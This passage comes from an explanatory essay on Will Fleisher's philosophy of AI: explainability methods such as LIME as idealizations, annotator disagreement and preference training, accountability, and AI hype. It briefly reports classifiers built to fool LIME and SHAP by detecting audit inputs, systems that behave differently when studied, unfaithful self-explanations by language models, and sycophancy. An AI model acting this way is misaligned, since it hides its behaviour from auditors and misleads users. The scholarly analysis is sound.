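Rudin advises using simple models from the start. Fleisher agrees that there is strong reason to do so when they are about as accurate, and this may happen fairly often. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez describes a study of 165,000 bail cases by Jongbin Jung and colleagues, in which a checklist using only a defendant's age and past failures to appear in court did as well as a black box trained on 64 features. A court using that checklist would not need LIME to explain it. But many developers think that neural networks are considerably more accurate for tasks such as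 translation and image recognition, so the objection still has to be answered for those tasks.

### Useful falsehoods

Fleisher rejects the third premise because scientists learn a great deal from models with both of the features it describes. One of these is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, where R is a constant, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas to the amount of gas n. It belongs to a model in which molecules take up almost no space and do not attract one another. No real molecules are like this, and the law becomes inaccurate at high pressures. The van der Waals equation allows for interactions between molecules and is accurate over a wider range. A student who learns the simpler law still comes to understand something about why gases behave as they do.

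A model of vampire bats departs further from the facts. The bats need to feed every night, and those that have fed regurgitate blood for those that have not. In 1984, Gerald Wilkinson explained how this sharing could evolve. He treated it as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better over time by cooperating with partners who cooperate. The model assumes that the bats interact in pairs, reproduce asexually and form an infinite population. These assumptions are all false, but they make the long-term benefit of sharing clear.

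Philosophers call such deliberate misrepresentations idealizations. Fleisher identifies three benefits of idealization and argues that LIME provides all of them. The first is simplification. LIME's equation is short enough to work out by hand. The second is flagging, which means marking a factor as irrelevant by giving it an obviously false value. The gas law sets the interactions between molecules to zero, and LIME greys out the parts of a photograph that did not affect the result. The third is focus, which means leaving out real causes to isolate the pattern of interest. The bat model leaves out the randomness of sexual reproduction, and LIME leaves out the effects of large changes to an application, because a borrower is more likely to manage small ones.

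For Fleisher, these benefits are evidence that a model's falsehoods are idealizations only if the model also succeeds in other ways, for example by making accurate predictions. The benefits alone don't prove that a model is any good, since anyone can invent a simple, false model.

This is enough to refute the third premise as a general claim. But a LIME report can make flagging and focus look the same. A flagged factor makes no difference, while a factor left out for focus does. In the loan example, "years at address" might have no effect in LIME's equation because the network ignores it, or because only a difference of twenty years would matter. A physicist knows which simplifications in the gas law are safe, but a borrower who sees no bar for "years at address" on the chart can't tell which explanation is correct.

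### Telling idealization from deception

Fleisher concedes that XAI methods may often fail in practice. LIME and SHAP, another popular method for ranking features, can identify different features as explaining the same decision. Páez adds that repeating the sampling can produce a different explanation. Such methods can also be manipulated. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built discriminatory classifiers that detected the artificial inputs LIME and SHAP use and gave unbiased results for those inputs, so the explanations hid the feature that drove the decisions.

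A sceptic might therefore ask how anyone can know that an XAI model represents the black box. Fleisher replies that scientists face the same problem with climate change and subatomic particles, which they can understand only through imperfect models, and that XAI models should meet the same standards of evidence. XAI researchers have an advantage over these scientists because they can run the black box on almost any input. But a lender could build a system that behaves differently when it is being studied, a problem physicists don't have when they study a gas.

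Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts that XAI methods should be judged as idealizations but argues that Fleisher does not show that any of them succeed. Some idealizations in science fail. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution reduced computation by assuming that pollution from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while pollution from farms could travel much further. The model therefore overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the modellers later removed the assumption.

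Sullivan suggests tests that would separate the good cases from the bad. One would require the explanation model to give the same output as the black box for every input. None of the leading methods does this. In one comparison the best reached about 85 per cent agreement, and LIME often scored lower. This test seems too strict if the aim is simplification, since the ideal gas law doesn't match real gases perfectly either. A more promising test is to remove every feature that the explanation marks as irrelevant and check whether the black box still makes the same decision. Sullivan knew of no experiment that did this, but thought the success of manipulation suggested that LIME and SHAP would not pass reliably.

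The purpose of an explanation also matters. If a bank's system refused a woman a loan mainly because of her gender, "pay off $3,000 of debt" might be good advice about how to get the loan but a very bad explanation of why she was refused. Sullivan thinks such advice is legitimate if the bank makes clear that it is advice. But what a person can change may be quite different from what caused the decision. This is a problem for Fleisher's third benefit, because he defends LIME's focus on small changes partly by pointing out that they are the ones people can act on.

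Páez doubts that the standard theories of idealization fit simple models of black boxes. Scientists use some idealizations temporarily and hope to remove them as their methods improve, but removing them from a simple model would just give back the black box. Other idealizations keep only the factors that made a difference. But many simple models can imitate the same black box equally well while relying on different features, so there is no unique set of factors to keep. Páez concludes that the value of these models lies in what people can do with them.

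Fleisher also requires that people be able to use an explanation, so he and Páez are close on this point. They disagree more about LIME. Páez argues that explanations of single decisions give people only scattered correlations, and that they first need a rough picture of the whole system, such as a small decision tree that imitates it. This is right for an auditor, who has to know how the system treats everyone, but a borrower who only wants to know why she was refused may need less. Either way, researchers should check whether people understand the explanations they are given. Páez cites a survey in which only 36 of 117 papers evaluating one type of explanation included a study with users.

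Fleisher has continued to work on the disagreement between methods. In *Idealization and Explainable AI*, an abstract for a 2022 philosophy of science conference, he suggests that the right idealization depends on the audience, and that this should guide the choice of method. In the abstract for a 2023 talk at the University of Rochester, *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization*, he calls disagreement one of the biggest problems for XAI. Choosing by audience would help if one method suited developers and another suited customers, but it would not help a borrower when LIME attributes a decision about her loan to her debt and SHAP attributes it to her income, since both explanations are meant for her.

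Sullivan suggests using several methods together, as chemists use incompatible models of the chemical bond, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh conflicting answers. Fleisher's CV on PhilPeople lists talks on the problem as late as June 2025 but no published paper devoted to it.

### Large language models

Fleisher's worked example is a classifier explained by LIME, a method from 2016. Large language models are harder to explain because they can do so many things. The closest equivalent to LIME's use of a second model is circuit tracing, a technique from the AI company Anthropic. As *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) describes it, researchers build a more interpretable substitute for the language model and use it to draw a graph of the active features and how they affect one another. They then prune the graph and test its connections by disturbing them.

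Fleisher's defence of LIME applies quite well to circuit tracing. The graph that circuit tracing produces is a deliberate simplification, and its makers can check whether interventions have the effects it predicts. It also represents steps inside the system, whereas LIME represents only how inputs relate to outputs. But *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* raises a difficulty. Neural networks succeeded partly because nobody had to supply them with a fixed scheme of human concepts, and an interpretable graph is an attempt to put such a scheme back. Fleisher could answer that a scheme the network does not use may still be a helpful idealization, but that would have to be shown case by case. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), existing methods explain only part of what happens, and only for processes simpler than the models' most advanced abilities.

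People can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, a 2025 survey of explainability for language models, warns that the reply may be plausible without reflecting how the model reached its answer. The rationalization objection is much stronger here than against LIME, which fits its equation to the recorded behaviour of the black box and warns the user when the fit is poor. A language model's explanation of its own answer has no such check, and calling the explanation an idealization would not provide one.

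## Work at Georgetown on disagreement, responsibility and AI hype

Fleisher teaches in Georgetown's philosophy department and has a research post at its Center for Digital Ethics, which says it aims to work out how a democratic society could use AI justly and legitimately. According to his curriculum vitae, he began with an introductory course on technology and ethics. He has since taught undergraduate courses on the ethical challenges of AI and on AI and epistemology, and a graduate seminar on the epistemology of AI and the internet. His research covers "contemporary and near-term AI systems", especially those that use machine learning, according to his National Fair Housing Alliance biography.

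Since 2023 he and Brian Berkey have organised the annual Penn-Georgetown Digital Ethics Workshop, where early-career researchers from philosophy, business ethics and computer science present new work. *All News and Announcements*, from Georgetown's Center for Digital Ethics, lists his 2025 interview with WUSA-9, a Washington television station, for a special programme on AI in the region.

Fleisher's earlier papers on fairness and explanation are about how to judge an existing system. Three papers from 2025 and 2026 focus more on the people who build AI systems, are responsible for them and make claims about them.

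### How a majority vote loses information

In January 2023 Fleisher and Sina Fazelpour of Northeastern University gave a talk at Stanford called "Resisting Algorithmic Homogenization". *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher 2025) develops the theme. They use the term "perspectival homogenization" for cases where part of the process of designing, testing or aligning an AI system suppresses relevant disagreement without justification.

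One of their main examples is hate speech. Suppose a company wants a classifier that detects it. The company pays annotators to label posts, shows each post to five of them, and keeps the majority's label. Some posts contain a coded insult that only 20 per cent of the annotators recognise, mostly people who have received it themselves. The chance that at least three of the five recognise it is

10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.058

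So about 94 per cent of these posts get the label "harmless". Yet at least one annotator spotted the insult in about 67 per cent of these posts, and the company deleted that information after paying for it. Adding annotators from the same pool would make things worse. With 15 per post, a majority would recognise the insult less than 1 per cent of the time. And if the company tests the classifier on labels collected the same way, it will count the classifier's failures as successes.

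These numbers are invented, but Fazelpour and Fleisher cite real classifiers that labelled posts in African American English as toxic or missed homophobic abuse. They add that a minority view can lose influence without disappearing, for example when developers average numerical ratings. It can also be missing from the start if the developers recruited no one who holds it.

Perspectival homogenization differs from algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations use the same model or very similar ones. If every employer buys the same hiring tool, an applicant whom it wrongly rejects has no other employer to try. Perspectival homogenization can occur within a single system. Several social media companies might recruit annotators in different countries and all ignore the dissenters among them. Each company would then have a different majority and different blind spots.

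The definition depends heavily on the words "relevant" and "without justification". Some annotators misread a post or click at random, and there is no need to keep their labels. A vote can therefore discard labels without doing harm. To tell whether it did harm, one has to know when disagreement is worth keeping, and Fazelpour and Fleisher spend most of the paper on that question.

They want developers to look for the problem at each step of the work, not only in the finished product. The firm that collects the labels usually can't see how the final model behaves, but it knows how it treats labelers who dissent. Catching the problem early also makes it easier to fix, because a fairness constraint on the finished classifier won't bring back labels the firm threw away.

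### Why disagreement is worth keeping

People from different backgrounds know different things. Annotators who check a health chatbot's conversations may need background knowledge, details of the case and a sense of how to interpret them. A mixed group has more of these to draw on, and its members are less likely to all make the same mistake. The group may also make better use of what it knows. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite research suggesting that people in socially similar groups overestimate how much knowledge they share and keep their doubts to themselves to fit in. These advantages don't matter much for routine tasks.

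Standpoint theory, from feminist philosophy, supports a stronger claim. Standpoint theorists hold that what people are in a position to know depends partly on their social situation. By reflecting together on their oppression and resisting it, members of a marginalised group can develop concepts and habits of attention that others lack. These make up a standpoint, and someone who has it is often a better judge of certain subjects. For example, a Black woman in the US may recognise that the seemingly flattering phrase "Strong Black Woman" can be a harmful stereotype. If the theory is right, a majority vote on hate speech may discard the labels of the best-qualified annotators.

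A standpoint takes work to achieve, so belonging to the group is not enough to have one, and outsiders can sometimes acquire it. Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore warn that recruiting annotators by demographic group can give developers false confidence. In the example above, raising the share of annotators who recognise the insult from 20 to 40 per cent would still leave about two-thirds of the posts with the wrong label.

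Arguing also helps people think, because opponents look for new evidence and for mistakes in each other's case. Fleisher had already made this point in defending endorsement. One piece of evidence is that groups whose members disagree do better at logic puzzles such as the Wason selection task. In this task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule. Many choose A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could.

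Finally, disagreement is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable one's own judgment is, as it was for the two friends splitting a restaurant bill. If annotators often disagreed about a certain kind of post, users should be more cautious about a classifier trained on their labels, but they can't know to be if the dataset contains only the winning labels.

Argument works best when people defend their views stubbornly, but higher-order evidence should make them less sure of those views. Fleisher's theory of endorsement removes much of this tension, because it allows someone to keep defending a view after losing confidence in it. An annotation tool could reflect this by asking people which label they would defend and how confident they are that it is right.

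### Decisions before, during and after a task

Before a task begins, developers have to decide whether disagreement would help and whom to include. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that disagreement can help even with objective tasks, although many researchers assume that it helps only with subjective ones, such as judging whether a joke is offensive, and that disagreement about facts is noise. Medical experts, for example, disagree about how to label clinical data, and their disagreements can be informative. Red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, also has right and wrong answers, but finding biological security threats takes several kinds of expertise. The epistemic case for listening to a minority may even be clearer in objective tasks, since there is a fact the minority could be right about.

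Developers decide whether participants can talk to one another during the task. Suppose one evaluator sees that a chatbot's answer could expose private information, because she knows of another dataset that an attacker could combine with it. Her colleagues see nothing wrong. If they all work alone, they can't learn from her, and the developer may dismiss her as an outlier. Fazelpour and Fleisher would have evaluators exchange their reasons.

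They admit that this takes time and can cause friction or open conflict. To limit these problems, they suggest controlling who communicates with whom, so that people encounter disagreement where it is most useful. They also suggest collecting reasons along with labels, which doesn't require a meeting. They do not estimate what either would cost, which matters for a project with millions of labels. Asking for reasons only when annotators disagree would be cheaper, but it would miss cases in which they all agree on the wrong label.

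Discussion can also destroy evidence. If five people separately choose the same label, their agreement is some reason to trust it. After a discussion, they may just be agreeing with whoever spoke most confidently. Developers could preserve that evidence by recording each person's label before the discussion as well as after it.

Fazelpour and Fleisher support publishing each annotator's label after the labeling is done, along with information about how the developers chose the annotators. Some systems can then leave a disagreement unresolved until they have to make a decision.

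Standpoint theory is the most controversial part of the argument. Oppression can deprive people of education and information, so it may not give them an advantage overall. Developers would also have to work out who has achieved a standpoint, often without having it themselves. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend partnerships with community leaders, experts and advocacy groups. But a developer who consults only one organisation may replace one dominant view with another.

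If the stronger claims fail, they say, the case for disagreement can rest on weaker ones. Feminist empiricists say that people in different social positions have different evidence, and the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright argues that any empiricist should accept much of what standpoint theorists believe. This weaker view is enough to handle the example of the coded insult, because people who have received it have evidence that others lack. But it gives less reason to defer to them when everyone has the same evidence.

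### Training models on people's judgments

The same problem arises in alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in accordance with human intentions and values. Developers commonly train language models partly on human preferences. People choose between pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, r. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. In a standard version, the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

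P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If 70 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B, A's score is about 0.85 higher, so the scores still reflect some of the disagreement. But a language model that learns to maximise its score will give answer A nearly every time, and the preferences of the other 30 per cent will have almost no effect on what it does.

Researchers in "pluralistic alignment" try to include a wider range of views. Fazelpour and Fleisher think that many methods in this field still lose the benefits of disagreement, because they are designed to find judgments that different groups can all accept and give participants little chance to argue. This is a good criticism if the aim is to find out what is true, but broad acceptance is valuable in itself when the aim is to choose rules for a system that everyone has to live with.

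Fazelpour and Fleisher also discuss sycophancy, the tendency of language models to echo the user's opinion, which is pronounced on topics where people disagree. Drawing on Fazelpour's earlier work with Maria De-Arteaga, they suggest that a model should present competing views evenly when the views are equally justified, and give each view space in proportion to its support when there is a justified consensus. Someone would have to decide which situation applies, and people disagree about that on many political questions.

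### Who answers for the harm

Several teams, often in different companies, may help build one AI system. If a hate-speech classifier fails because an annotation firm discarded dissenting labels, the firm can point out that it did not deploy the classifier, and the company that did can say it never saw those labels. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) describes it alongside three other barriers to accountability she identified: developers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it.

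Fleisher wrote *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2025) with Cibralic, Basl, Ricks and Smith. They respond to the problems of many hands, bugs and blaming the computer by distinguishing responsibility from accountability. Responsibility, in their sense, concerns everyday praise and blame, while accountability depends on the rules by which an organisation encourages or penalises certain behaviour. Vierkant's *Does Accountability Require Agency?* (2026) gives the example of a chief executive who has to answer questions, apologise and resign because of harm an AI system caused. The rules can require this even if she did everything anyone could reasonably expect of her.

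Such rules give people in charge a reason to be careful. They also make it easier to admit that nobody deserves much blame, since someone will still have to answer for the harm. Ordinary blame remains useful for problems too new or small for anyone to have written a rule about them.

Vierkant points out that Nissenbaum meant accountability in the traditional sense, which includes blame. The new rules may therefore leave her original problem unsolved, because a victim who wants to know who was at fault might learn only who had the duty to resign.

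Vierkant also asks whom the rules may penalise. Fleisher and his co-authors say that a person must have some connection to the harm, so it would make little sense to penalise a stranger on another continent. But they justify accountability by its good effects, and penalising people who could not have prevented a harm might sometimes have good effects too. In basketball, team fouls count against players who committed none, and hardly anyone objects. When a company pays compensation, its cleaners may lose a pay rise. Fleisher and his co-authors reject collective punishment as unfair and bad for morale. Vierkant replies that fairness normally means getting what one deserves, and that their account was not supposed to rely on desert.

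They could answer that fairness also concerns the terms on which people accept a job. A chief executive takes on the risk of dismissal along with a high salary and the power to prevent harm, whereas a cleaner gets neither the salary nor the power. This would explain, without relying on blame, why the rules should target powerful people. It would not show that collective penalties are always wrong, and the basketball example suggests they aren't.

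### Inductive risk and AI hype

Fleisher's CV lists *Inductive Risk of AI Hype* for the June 2026 FAccT conference in Montreal, a meeting on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. He had given talks under that title since January 2025, including one at Harvard. Inductive risk, an idea from the philosophy of science, is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim, weighed by the harm each error would do. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence scientists need depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, they should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

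Let a be the cost of wrongly accepting a claim, b the cost of wrongly rejecting it, and p the probability that it is true. Accepting the claim has the lower expected cost when

p > a / (a + b)

Suppose a vendor tells a hospital that its AI system reads scans as well as a radiologist. If wrongly accepting the claim would be nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the hospital should be more than 90 per cent confident before relying on the system. Suppose a researcher also warns the hospital that an AI model can break into its network. If ignoring a real threat would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should take precautions once the probability passes 10 per cent. A hospital that is 50 per cent confident in each claim should therefore act on the warning and turn down the vendor.

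Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and leave decisions to others. This is good advice for a technical report, but it doesn't help the hospital, which has to decide. In either case, the consequences of a mistake should affect what people do, not how confident they are. That fits Fleisher's view that the usefulness of a belief is no reason to hold it.

*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) adopts a definition of hype as the misrepresentation and inflation of what AI can do, and includes technical blog posts and keynote talks among its sources. Thais (2024) warns in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* that overestimating a technology can expose the public to dangerous products, narrow the range of research and lead to bad policy.

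Understating AI can also do harm. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) discusses a 2018 claim that machine translation had become as good as human translation. Critics were right to reject the claim because the experiment behind it was flawed, but by 2025 it looked much more reasonable. Anyone who had treated the flaw as evidence of a lasting limit would have been badly prepared.

Demanding strong evidence is riskier when the claim is a warning. *Position* (2026) argues for stronger evidence in research on misaligned AI, but acknowledges that high standards may be unwise if missing a real danger would be far worse than a false alarm. Calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent.

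Judgments about what AI can't do may also go out of date quickly. When the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, in November 2024, leading models solved fewer than 2 per cent of the problems. The next month OpenAI reported a score of about 25 per cent for its o3 model.

A vendor can still oversell a hiring tool while AI as a whole improves quickly, so buyers should keep asking for evidence about that product. But a government that dismisses every bold prediction as hype may leave itself too little time to prepare for the risks.
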